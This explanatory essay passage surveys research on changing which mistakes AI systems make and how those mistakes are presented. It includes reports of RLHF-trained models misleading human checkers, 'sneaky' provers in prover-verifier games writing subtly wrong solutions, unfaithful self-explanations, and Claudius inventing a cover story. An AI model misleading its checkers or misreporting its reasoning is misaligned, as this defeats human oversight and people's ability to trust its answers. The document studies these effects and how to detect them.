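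With a gentler setting, Bertinetto and colleagues reduced the average severity of mistakes on pictures of 1,010 species from 2.43 to 2.33, while the error rate stayed at 44.0 per cent. But Garg, Sani and Anand (2022), in *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity*, trained the ordinary network better and reduced its error rate to 36.4 per cent. Their best version of the gentler method had an error rate of 41.5 per cent, and its mistakes were no milder than the ordinary network's. The earlier improvement may therefore have depended on comparison with a less well-trained ordinary network.

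Karthik and colleagues applied a rule that textbooks had described by 1973, choosing the label with the lowest expected cost, to ordinary networks, with heights in the tree as the costs. The table compares this rule with methods that retrain the network, and also includes a method from *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (Liang and Davis, 2025). CLIP labels a picture by matching it with written descriptions. Liang and Davis left its networks unchanged and replaced only the descriptions, using ones that ChatGPT had written to distinguish each label from its neighbours in the tree, for instance by explaining how a cleaver looks different from a letter opener.

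| Method | Pictures | Error rate | Average severity | Network changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertinetto and colleagues, strong penalty | 608 kinds of things | 31.6% → 37.2% | 6.97 → 6.58 | Yes |
| Lowest expected cost | 608 kinds of things | 30.6% → 30.7% | 7.05 → 6.99 | No |
| Lowest expected cost | 1,010 species | 36.4% → 36.5% | 2.39 → 2.33 | No |
| Garg and colleagues, retraining | 1,010 species | 36.4% → 36.4% | 2.39 → 2.28 | Yes |
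| Lowest expected cost, with CLIP | 998 kinds of things | 23.4% → 23.5% | 5.46 → 5.39 | No |
| Liang and Davis, new descriptions | 998 kinds of things | 23.4% → 22.9% | 5.46 → 5.38 | No |

Severity isn't comparable between sets of pictures, because the trees differ in height. Within each set, the rule nearly passes both checks. It lowers accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point and doesn't change the network. But it achieves very little, since a 0.06 fall in severity is a small fraction of one level of the tree. Retraining by Garg and colleagues did a little better on species but reduced severity by only 0.02 on the 608 kinds of things.

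### Aircraft from the right manufacturer

Liu and Zhuang (2026) report a larger effect in *H²EDL*. They trained networks to recognise 100 variants of aircraft. An ordinary network compares all the variants at once. Theirs works down a tree from manufacturer to family to variant, making a decision at each branch and multiplying the probabilities along the way. When it got the variant wrong, it still named an aircraft from the right manufacturer 46.2 per cent of the time, compared with 38.9 per cent for the ordinary network.

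The two networks' accuracy on variants was statistically indistinguishable, at 54.9 and 53.6 per cent with each variant weighted equally. A small difference could easily go undetected with three training runs of each network, but this is still the clearest case here of a changed error pattern at roughly the same error rate. It doesn't pass the other check, because Liu and Zhuang changed both the network's final stage and its training.

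It is less clear how much the network's knowledge changed. Liu and Zhuang also added up each network's probabilities by manufacturer and took the manufacturer with the highest total. By this method, the two networks named the right manufacturer almost equally often, 78.0 and 77.1 per cent of the time. The ordinary network may have had much of the same information about manufacturers but lost it when it had to pick one variant. If so, a different decision rule might have recovered part of the improvement without retraining.

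### Mild mistakes and human-like mistakes

A mild mistake isn't necessarily a human-like one. Bertinetto and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a self-driving car, for which mistaking a person for a tree would be much worse than mistaking a lamppost for a tree. But WordNet, the dictionary of related words behind one of their label hierarchies, groups people and trees together as organisms and classes lampposts as artefacts. In a hierarchy built that way, mistaking a person for a tree is the milder error, though few people would make it in daylight.

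A developer who wanted human-like mistakes could instead base the penalties on the mistakes people make. Confusing two labels would get a low penalty if many people confuse them and a high one if nobody does. The same rule would then favour wrong answers that people also give. Replacing one wrong label with another would change misclassification agreement but not κ.

A system's accuracy and the severity of its mistakes are also related, though neither determines the other. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) scored 18 models on naming organisms and measured the severity of each wrong answer by how many taxonomic ranks separated it from the correct one. The more accurate models usually made milder mistakes (the rank correlation between accuracy and severity was −0.66), but the model with the mildest mistakes ranked only twelfth in accuracy.

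### When one mistake is much worse than another

Costs based on a tree are symmetrical, so calling a cat a toaster is as bad as calling a toaster a cat, but many real costs aren't symmetrical. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses a simple case in which a language model has to choose between acting and holding back. Let *p* be the probability that action is needed, *a* the cost of acting needlessly and *b* the cost of failing to act when needed. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*)*a* and the expected cost of holding back is *pb*, so acting is better when *p* is greater than *a* / (*a* + *b*).

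Suppose a missed illness is 19 times as harmful as a needless hospital referral. To minimise expected harm, a system should refer any patient whose probability of illness is above 1/20, or 5 per cent. Among 100 patients who each have a 6 per cent probability, referring no one leads to 6 missed illnesses, which are as harmful as 114 needless referrals, while referring everyone leads to 94 needless referrals. Referring everyone therefore does less harm, but it raises the error rate from 6 to 94 per cent. When the harms are this unequal, changing which mistakes the system makes also changes how many it makes.

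Mentioning the costs might also change a language model's estimate of the probability. To check for this, the researchers first gave the model the evidence with no mention of actions or costs, and averaged five estimates. In a new conversation, they gave it the same evidence together with the costs and asked for both a probability and a decision. If the new probability differs from the average, the model's estimate depends on the costs. If it is the same but the decision doesn't follow from it, the model has misapplied the rule.

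The paper reports that models without special training fail even in this simple setting. Its remedy is to train them. A developer who didn't want to change the model could instead ask it only for the probability and have an ordinary program use that to work out the decision.

### Chess programs that blunder like people

A system can use penalties for different mistakes only if someone writes them down first, and nobody has a complete list of what makes a mistake human-like. A system can instead learn the pattern from people's behaviour. Chess is well suited to this because enormous numbers of human games have been recorded, and the best chess programs, which are far stronger than any person, can identify the mistakes in them.

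A conventional chess engine looks for the move most likely to win. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduces Maia, which predicts the move a person would play. If the person in the training game gave away a bishop, giving it away is the correct prediction. Maia is a modified version of AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, and users can set it to predict players of a particular skill level. The researchers also extended their methods to predict when a person is about to make a serious mistake. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a successor.

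McIlroy-Young and colleagues report that Maia matched human moves much more often than earlier approaches. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), existing engines predicted human moves poorly. That comparison alone would not show that Maia has a more human style. A full-strength engine's moves will differ from an amateur's partly because they are better.

A fairer comparison for Maia is an engine weakened until it wins about as often as the amateur whose moves Maia predicts. The engine can be limited in how many moves ahead it looks, or made to play a bad move at random occasionally. The first kind of engine will spot every trap within its range, including ones most amateurs would miss, but will miss everything beyond it. The second may give away its queen in a quiet position where no amateur would. Both can have the same rating as the amateur, so if Maia predicts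 the amateur's moves better than these engines do, its playing strength can't be the explanation.

Chess players of equal strength can still make different numbers of mistakes, because a rating depends on results, and one lost queen can do as much damage as a dozen slightly inferior moves. This comparison therefore fixes only the total harm that mistakes do.

Predicting people's moves is also different from playing like them. If 60 per cent of amateurs find the right move in a position, 25 per cent make one blunder and 15 per cent make another, a program that always plays the most likely human move will get the position right every time. Over a whole game it would avoid many of the blunders that individual amateurs make, and so could play better than the people it learned from. If it chose moves at random in proportion to their probabilities, it would blunder in this position 40 per cent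 of the time, as amateurs do. The same network can therefore have different error rates depending on how the program picks a move from its predictions.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues say that the relation between a system's performance and how well it matches people is poorly understood. Maia's internal processes certainly differ from those of a conventional chess engine, so it isn't an example of changing only the mistakes. Its success also doesn't show that it blunders for human reasons, since it only needs to have learned which blunders people tend to make in which positions.

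### Simulated pupils

Teachers in training could practise on a simulated pupil if it made the mistakes real pupils make. Language models are an obvious choice for this role, but they can usually do the maths correctly. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) describes a large body of research on this problem. Much of it involves training models further so that they reliably predict pupils' errors in mathematics.

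Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, created artificial examples for this kind of training. Their method relies on consistency between a misconception and a wrong answer. For example, a pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger gets 247 for 542 − 389. This example is consistent if the misconception leads to 247 and someone who sees 247 can work back to the misconception. Training on such examples made models better at giving the wrong answer a particular misconception would produce and at identifying the misconception behind a wrong answer.

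A convincing simulated student also needs to get some problems right. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a "student model" as one that has acquired a single misconception and still reasons correctly about problems the misconception doesn't affect. If the misconception affects 30 of the 100 problems on a test, the model should get those 30 wrong and the other 70 right. A model that failed 30 problems at random would have the same error rate, but a teacher would find no misconception to correct.

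The same paper sets a harder goal for a "tutor model", which has to learn many misconceptions and still solve every type of problem correctly when asked to. A model that achieved this could give either the right answer or a pupil's wrong one, depending on its instructions. Training would have changed its internal processes, but switching between the two kinds of answer would then need no further change to the network. A wrong answer would not be evidence that the model couldn't solve the problem.

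A simulated pupil may still use correct knowledge that it is supposed to lack. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) proposes a test for this based on how the pupil responds to feedback. A faithful simulation should switch to the right answer only when the feedback addresses the misconception, and should otherwise keep its answer or argue.

Suppose the simulated pupil has answered 247 and the teacher says, "When the top digit is smaller, you have to borrow." A real pupil might now get 153. If the teacher had only said, "Make sure your columns line up," a real pupil with this misconception would check the columns and still get 247. A simulated pupil that switches to 153 after the second remark has used knowledge the pupil isn't supposed to have. It may have treated any comment from the teacher as a sign that the answer was wrong, and then solved the problem correctly.

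This test is stricter than comparing wrong answers. Two simulators could give the same wrong answers to every problem on a worksheet, but only one might respond to teaching as a pupil would. A trainee teacher who practised on the other would wrongly conclude that any feedback works.

### Changing what a network treats as similar

A vision network represents each picture as a long list of numbers, and it is more likely to confuse pictures whose lists are similar. People also find some things more alike than others. If the network gave similar lists to the pictures people find alike, its confusions might match theirs too.

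*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler et al., 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) builds on this idea. The levels matter because people judge similarity at more than one of them. A tabby is more like a Persian than like a dog, and both cats are more like a dog than like a toaster. One way to teach a network these relations would be to collect people's answers to odd-one-out questions and adjust the network until it gives the same answers.

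A developer who did this would be deliberately changing the network's internal processes, because its right and wrong answers both depend on how it represents the picture. This kind of alignment is therefore the strongest challenge to the idea that the error pattern can be set separately. If accuracy also changed, comparing the network before and after alignment would not show which new mistakes came from the human-like similarities. A fair test would need an unaligned network of equal accuracy for comparison.

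Liang and Davis found that CLIP made fewer severe mistakes than vision transformers that learned only from labels. Learning from captions may have taught CLIP that cats have more in common with dogs than with toasters, whereas training on labels alone counts every wrong answer as equally wrong. The systems differ in other ways too, so the result doesn't prove that captions made the difference.

Bertinetto and colleagues also tested what happens when the similarities make no sense. They shuffled the labels in the tree, so that an insect might count as a close relative of a mushroom, and repeated the training. The networks became very bad at keeping their mistakes within the new categories. Their error rates were sometimes lower than with the real tree, so they could still recognise things well enough, but they couldn't easily learn to confuse things that have no visual features in common.

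Developers can't give a system just any error pattern. Human-like patterns may be among the easier ones to teach, because human categories often group things that look alike. But a network that agrees with people about which things are similar may not reach its judgements the same way.

### Why there is less to change when errors are rare

Changing which mistakes a system makes without changing how many works best when no label is clearly the most probable. Karthik and colleagues proved that if the costs come from a tree and the most probable label has a probability above 0.5, choosing the label with the lowest expected cost always gives that same label.

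This follows from comparing the most probable label with any rival, where *h* is the penalty for confusing the two. Switching to the rival adds *h* to the penalty whenever the most probable label is right, which happens more than half the time. In the remaining cases, switching reduces the penalty by at most *h*, so it increases the average penalty. In the example of the toaster and the cats, raising the toaster's probability from 0.40 to anything above 0.50 would keep "toaster" as the answer, however high the penalty for confusing it with a cat.

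If a classifier's probabilities are accurate and it gives its answers a 95 per cent probability on 900 pictures and 40 per cent on another 100, it makes about 45 mistakes on the first group and 60 on the second. The rule can affect only those 60. A better network that gives its answers a 95 per cent probability on all 1,000 pictures makes about 50 mistakes, and the rule can't change any of them.

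Overconfidence also leaves the rule fewer answers to work on, because it pushes more of the network's top probabilities above 0.5, but it doesn't reduce errors. When Liu and Zhuang trained the ordinary aircraft network for twice as long, its accuracy didn't improve, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 19.5 to 24.1 percentage points.

The limit applies only to the first answer. Many systems offer a list of suggestions, and the rule can reorder everything below the top one. On the pictures of species, Garg and colleagues found that the rule reduced the average distance between the right label and the first five suggestions from 1.97 to 1.32 levels, while the error rate hardly changed. Someone using an app to identify a beetle would see more beetles on the list.

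Retraining can get around the limit because it changes the probabilities. But rare errors make its effects hard to detect and lower the maximum κ between the system and people who err more often. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a system would make only about ten mistakes on 1,000 pictures of aircraft. An improvement as large as the one Liu and Zhuang found, from 39 to 46 per cent of mistakes that got the manufacturer right, would affect less than one picture.

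## Changing how a mistake looks to the person reading it

A developer can also change only how a wrong answer is presented. Suppose a system answers 247 for 542 − 389 because it always subtracts the smaller digit in each column from the larger. It could give only the number, show its working (9 − 2 = 7, 8 − 4 = 4, 5 − 3 = 2), or add the sentence "I borrowed where necessary and checked the result by adding back." The error rate and error pattern are the same in all three cases. But showing the working lets a reader detect the mistake, explain it and predict the next one. The added sentence is false and gives the reader a reason not to check.

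### Training on approval

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is a popular way to adjust a language model. People rate the model's answers or choose between pairs of them. Because asking people about every answer would cost too much, the developer trains a second program, the *reward model*, to imitate their judgments. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

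The developer wants correct answers, but raters can reward only answers that seem correct to them. If raters overlook subtle errors or favour a confident tone, the reward model will learn to do the same, and the language model can then score higher without being right more often.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could check a model's answers before and after the model was trained with RLHF. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. People had three minutes to judge the answer and could consult the passage. In a programming task, they had ten minutes to judge a short program and could run it.

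For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed two simple tests, because a trial had shown that people mostly check code with a few simple tests of their own.

The model's correctness hardly changed in any of the three set-ups, but people approved of its answers more and caught fewer of the wrong ones.

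| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers that people approved | Checkers' overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The figures for wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question in the reading task had only one wrong answer, so both versions of the model made the same mistake and differed only in how they argued for it. This makes the task a nearly ideal test of how the presentation of a mistake affects readers. The change in argument made people about 24 percentage points more likely to accept the mistake.

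Before training, the arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. One began by defending the first answer and ended by defending the second. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so checkers had to rely on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the checkers wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the official tests, while its predecessor's passed 58.3 per cent of the official tests. Readers can't find the faulty line in a program they can't follow, so the mistake is harder to explain as well as to detect.

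Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code behind these results and found that the model usually could not have learned to answer correctly. The code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage, so it could score an argument only on how it sounded. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

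Chandna and his co-authors then repeated the training with full passages and a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the part with human checkers. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has happened in products whose developers trained them on users' feedback. They question how far the 2024 results apply to ordinary training with paid raters.

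That doubt seems justified. A model that can't see the passage can improve its score only by arguing more persuasively, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often normal training has this effect. The objection matters much less for the finding about presentation, because the checkers did have the passages and better arguments still persuaded them to accept wrong answers. Wen and colleagues also trained a model by rewarding correctness instead, and it misled people far less often when it was wrong.

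### Training for checkability

Rewarding correctness alone can cause a different problem by making a model's solutions harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems and rewarded it only for the right final answer. It became much more accurate, but its written solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors checking these solutions as checking those from less heavily trained models.

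The researchers' remedy was a *prover-verifier game*. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much weaker one, the verifier, judges them. In the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in pretraining. It stands in for a person who might be unable to solve a problem but could check a clear solution. The training runs in rounds:

1. The researchers, who know the right answers, train the verifier to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
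2. They instruct the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and a sneaky one for incorrect solutions that it finds convincing.
3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training material, including those that fooled it, and start again with fresh copies of both models.

A trick that worked in one round should therefore fail in the next, so the sneaky prover has to find another.

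The table shows how the rewards work in the version that improved legibility the most. The scores are invented, and each is relative to the average score for solutions to the same problem.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Incorrect but convincing | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Correct but unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 |
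| Incorrect and unconvincing | −2 | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover gains nothing from being right unless its solution is also easier to accept than its other attempts.

The game is designed to produce *completeness* and *soundness*. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that no sneaky prover can get an incorrect solution accepted. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the game has a stable outcome exactly when both properties hold, though real models can only approximate them.

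The researchers also tested whether people benefited, giving 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution from a balanced mix of correct and incorrect ones. By the last round, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the original model's, even though the prover now solved many more problems. But the prover's own accuracy improved only about half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. The researchers call this shortfall a *legibility tax*.

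The benefit was in detection, but the main result combines accepting correct solutions with rejecting incorrect ones, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from catching mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues also distinguish legibility, as they define it, from an account of how the prover reasoned. A person could use a clear solution to check an answer without learning why the model makes mistakes or where it will make the next one.

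When the verifier was about ten times weaker than in the main experiment, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, and the solutions were again hard to read. So a weak verifier can be a useful substitute for a person, but only if it is neither too weak nor too strong.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to spot. In one of OpenAI's examples, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly calculated Shawna's age as 9 but then multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. In the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. Every multiplication in the later solution is right, so a reader has to check it against the question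 to find the error.

People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over successive rounds. This result comes from a pilot with only ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness may have contributed. Still, the helpful and sneaky provers were the same model with different instructions, so the training that taught it to write solutions people could check also taught it to write wrong solutions that people were more likely to miss.

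### Separating the answer from its explanation

The loss of accuracy may be avoidable. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, divided the work between two models, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. A solver learns only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrites the solution so that a weak verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's answer.

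The solver got 57.0 per cent of 1,024 maths problems right, and translating its solutions lowered that only to 56.9 per cent. A single model trained in much the same way as Kirchner's prover got 22.3 per cent. Kim and Lee used small, old models, and they acknowledge that the single model may also have scored low because it had no chance to reason privately before writing its proof.

Kim and Lee's definition of checkability is also better suited to studying mistakes, because it separates a model's error rate from its legibility. Under the earlier definition, a prover had to be right every time to count as fully checkable. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the translated solution when the answer is right and reject it, however it is worded, when the answer is wrong. A model could then be wrong on 43 per cent of problems and still be fully checkable, because the verifier would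 reject all of those answers. To encourage this, the training penalises the translator when it makes a solver's wrong answer look more convincing than average.

Kim and Lee report that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured, but they did not test the translations on people. These changes could help a reader find a flaw, or they could make a flawed solution look more professional. Until someone gives both versions to human checkers, the gain in accuracy is much better established than any improvement in people's ability to find mistakes.

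### Stated reasons and actual causes

A translated solution can be a sound argument for an answer without describing how the solver found it. Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it ends with the same answer, as 99.8 per cent of theirs did, so the steps in between can be entirely new. A model explaining its own answer can also give reasons that differ from its real method, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it described the method of addition taught in school.

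A reader can sometimes check an answer for mistakes without knowing how the model arrived at it. For example, a proof's conclusion is true if every step is valid. But to explain or predict mistakes, the reader needs to know what affected the answer.

Suppose a model advises an employer to reject a job applicant and lists five reasons, including a gap in employment and a lack of references. An investigator could change one detail of the application at a time and see when the advice changes. If removing the gap reverses the advice but supplying references does not, then of these two reasons, only the gap mattered. The investigator could then ask readers who had seen only the original advice to guess which reasons mattered. If they did no better than chance, the list would tell them little about when the model would reject other applicants, even if it sounded sensible.

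Text written during a model's reasoning raises the same problem, and researchers don't agree on what makes such text legible. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that some researchers ask whether a weak checker can reject bad answers, while others ask whether a person can read and follow the text. It also warns that reasoning can be coherent from step to step and still skip a critical step that only a strong model could fill in. A reader might therefore find the text clear but be unable to check its conclusion.

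### Fluent translations

In translation, a reader can sometimes compare the output with the original. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, tested whether this comparison is enough to reveal what a readable version leaves out. They showed 306 English speakers original English texts beside versions that a system had supposedly translated into Chinese and back. The researchers had actually prepared these versions in advance by having ChatGPT-4 paraphrase each text to make it easy to read. For some participants, a researcher had then revised the paraphrase to restore lost content.

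Half the texts were simple stories, and the other half came from an old translation of Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, with sentences averaging 72 words. The table compares the easy-to-read versions with the more faithful ones. Word overlap is the share of meaningful words across the original and the new version that appear in both.

| | Word overlap, easy version | Word overlap, faithful version | Quality rating out of 7, easy version | Quality rating out of 7, faithful version |
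|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple stories | 38% | 71% | 5.27 | 5.85 |
| *Meditations* | 14% | 45% | 5.21 | 5.23 |

For the simple stories, people rated the faithful version higher and trusted the system more, so fluency did not keep them from noticing the missing content. For the *Meditations*, the faithful version again kept far more of the original, but its ratings were no higher. Mao and colleagues call this an *evaluability gap*, meaning that people had access to the evidence but their judgments did not reflect it.

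This is probably because people can't easily see what a translation has lost if they struggle to understand the original. That would be unfortunate, because people are most likely to want a readable version of a text they find difficult. But the participants gave only one overall rating for each text, so some may have noticed the omissions and thought the simpler wording was worth it. The two kinds of text also differed in age, subject and genre, and the researchers tested the easy and faithful versions at different times. The results are good evidence that showing people the source doesn't guarantee they will use it, but weaker evidence about why.

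Participants in this experiment didn't have to find particular errors. A stricter test would ask people to mark each place where the translation had changed the meaning, in both a fluent version and an awkward version containing the same errors. An awkward sentence prompts readers to ask whether something went wrong. Mao and colleagues cite earlier research in which readers reacted strongly to awkward machine translations but were much less sensitive to fluent ones that failed to convey the full meaning.

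### Stated confidence

A system could prompt the same question by admitting doubt. Suppose it answers 100 questions, gets 20 wrong and adds "I'm not sure" to 30 of its answers. If those 30 include 15 of the mistakes, half of the doubtful answers are wrong, compared with about 7 per cent of the others, and a reader who checks only the doubtful answers will find most of the mistakes. The system would sound just as modest if it expressed doubt at random, but the 30 doubtful answers would then include only about 6 of the mistakes, no more than a reader would expect to find in any 30 answers.

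The reader's own confidence also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If a longer explanation raises a reader's confidence from 60 to 80 per cent for right and wrong answers alike, the reader feels better informed but is no better at telling them apart. Mao and colleagues cite evidence that explanations can raise people's confidence without making them better judges of accuracy. Wen and colleagues also cite studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive or long-winded.

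Wen's checkers also stated how confident they were. After the model was trained, checkers in the reading task were more often completely certain that a wrong answer was right. Programmers also became more confident in wrong programs, but the increase was mainly in ratings of 75 per cent, perhaps because they knew how easily bugs go unnoticed. The absolute confidence levels are hard to interpret because the researchers paid people in a way that discouraged them from saying they were unsure.

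A developer might base a warning on signals inside the model instead of its wording. Wen and colleagues tested one such detector, and it identified flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than guessing on their own model, whose misleading programs had emerged from training on simple tests. A confidence label based on that detector would have reassured readers while giving them little information about whether those programs were correct.

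Another option is to show people an argument against the answer. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), models wrote criticisms of summaries, and people found flaws in the same summaries much more often when they could read these criticisms. In Wen's reading task, by contrast, the text around a wrong answer made the answer look better. A model's criticism can also make a good summary look flawed, so a fair test would count how many sound passages people reject as well as how many mistakes they find.

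### Explaining a failure afterwards

Even when a mistake is obvious to everyone, the way it is presented can help people explain it and predict the next one. In robotics, as Kirchner and colleagues mention, "legibility" refers to how well an observer can infer a robot's intention from its actions. If a robot stops beside a crate, an onlooker can't tell whether its battery is flat, it has misunderstood an instruction or the crate is too heavy. If it grips the crate and strains upwards, the onlooker can see what it was trying to do. They may then reasonably trust it with lighter crates, but they would be wrong to think it any more capable of lifting this one.

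A warning about a system's weak point can also be used well or badly. Suppose an airport scanner raises 20 false alarms, 15 of them because it mistakes hairdryers for weapons. If a guard learns this and looks for a hairdryer whenever the alarm sounds, she can recognise three-quarters of the false alarms. But the explanation might make the scanner's mistakes seem understandable, so she trusts it more overall. That extra trust would be undeserved, because the scanner makes as many mistakes as before, and knowing about hairdryers doesn't help her notice a weapon it has missed.

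*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on machines that apologise. It describes three functions of an apology: comforting the person affected, showing that the offender accepts a standard of behaviour, and providing information about what went wrong. Only the third improves legibility. A chatbot that says "I'm so sorry, that must have been frustrating" may repair its relationship with the user without helping them predict when it will fail again. "I can't read handwritten dates, so please type them" is less warm but lets the user avoid the next mistake.

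In early experiments, apologies could restore trust, but the effects were mixed. Harland and colleagues cite one in which an apology did much more to restore a system's likeability than its perceived intelligence. That seems reasonable, since an apology shows goodwill but not greater ability. They also point out that too much trust can put users at risk, and too little can stop them from using a system that would help. Measuring only whether trust recovers doesn't show whether people end up with too much or too little. An experiment would also need to measure whether they relied on the system when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong.

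Harland and colleagues count following through as part of an apology, but language models can easily produce the words without following through. While managing Anthropic's office shop, Claudius promised to end discounts and told a story about a meeting with security to explain why it had claimed to have a body. Both sounded like reasonable responses to a mistake, but anyone who relied on them would have been wrong about the next week's prices or the reason for the claim.

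## How people judge machine mistakes in experiments

People react both to a mistake and to the explanation or apology that comes with it. Researchers can find out which mistakes bother people most by showing them systems that fail equally often but on different cases.

Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, used sentences in which shoppers described a laptop or a jacket they wanted to buy. The researchers first asked 54 people to guess the product from single sentences. Everyone could tell that "it needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too" described a jacket, so the researchers counted it as easy. About 70 to 80 per cent of people guessed right on the sentences the researchers called difficult, and only about half did on the "impossible" ones. One of these, "I am going to buy a new cheap one", was about a laptop but could just as well have been about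 a jacket.

Another 225 people then saw 30 sentences each, with labels from one of five invented classifiers. Three of the classifiers labelled the same sentences, ten from each group, and each got eight wrong, so all three were 73 per cent accurate. One made all its mistakes on easy sentences, one on difficult sentences and one on impossible sentences. The other two classifiers made no mistakes. Participants said whether they agreed with each label and, at the end, estimated how many of the 30 were correct.

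| Where the mistakes fell | Actual accuracy | Labels people agreed with | Accuracy people estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 73% | 64% | 66% |
| Difficult sentences | 73% | 79% | 73% |
| Impossible sentences | 73% | 86% | 78% |
| No mistakes, same 30 sentences | 100% | 89% | 82% |
| No mistakes, 30 easy sentences | 100% | 99% | 95% |

Participants judged the classifier that made mistakes on easy sentences to be 12 percentage points less accurate than the one that made mistakes on impossible sentences. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that this is because obvious mistakes are easier to remember. People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the *availability heuristic*.

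Their figures better fit a simpler explanation, that people missed many of the mistakes on the harder sentences. People who saw obvious mistakes disagreed with about 11 labels and later estimated that about 10 had been wrong. If obvious mistakes were especially memorable, that estimate should have been higher than the number they had marked. People who saw mistakes on impossible sentences disagreed with only about 4 labels but later estimated that between 6 and 7 had been wrong. The gap between the classifiers was already there when people judged the sentences one by one, and it shrank when they looked back.

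Participants also tended to accept a label when they were unsure. One wrote that they had said yes unless the label obviously couldn't apply. On the impossible sentences with eight wrong labels out of ten, people agreed with 67 per cent of the labels. A system whose mistakes fall where people are unsure can therefore seem more accurate than it is. Papenmeier and colleagues propose a measure that weights each mistake by how much it lowers perceived accuracy, but they warn that training a system to score well on it could lead users to trust the system too much.

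The researchers didn't tell participants who or what had produced the labels, so the results might have been the same if participants had been told it was a careless shop assistant. The results don't depend on beliefs about how machines work.

### Projecting human difficulty onto a machine

Such beliefs matter more when people have to guess how a machine will do on a new task. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people make these guesses by human projection, and their model of it has two parts. First, people assume that success depends on how able the solver is and how difficult the task is. Secondly, they judge how difficult a task is for a machine partly by how difficult it is for people:

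perceived difficulty for the machine = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the machine

The number λ is between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly someone projects human difficulty onto a machine. Suppose people fail a problem 10 per cent of the time and a machine fails it 40 per cent of the time. Someone who doesn't project at all (λ = 0) expects the machine to fail 40 per cent of the time. Someone who projects completely (λ = 1) expects it to fail 10 per cent of the time, as people do, and someone with a λ of 0.5 expects 25 per cent.

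The model predicts that people will expect a machine to do worse on problems that people find harder. It also predicts what people will learn from seeing the machine succeed or fail. For example, a strong pupil might solve 98 per cent of easy problems and 60 per cent of hard ones, while a weak pupil might solve 80 per cent of the easy problems and 20 per cent of the hard ones.

| What a teacher sees | Strong pupil | Weak pupil | What it suggests |
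|---|---|---|---|
| Failure on an easy problem | 2% | 20% | Weak pupil, by 10 to 1 |
| Failure on a hard problem | 40% | 80% | Weak pupil, by 2 to 1 |
| Success on an easy problem | 98% | 80% | Strong pupil, by about 1.2 to 1 |
| Success on a hard problem | 60% | 20% | Strong pupil, by 3 to 1 |

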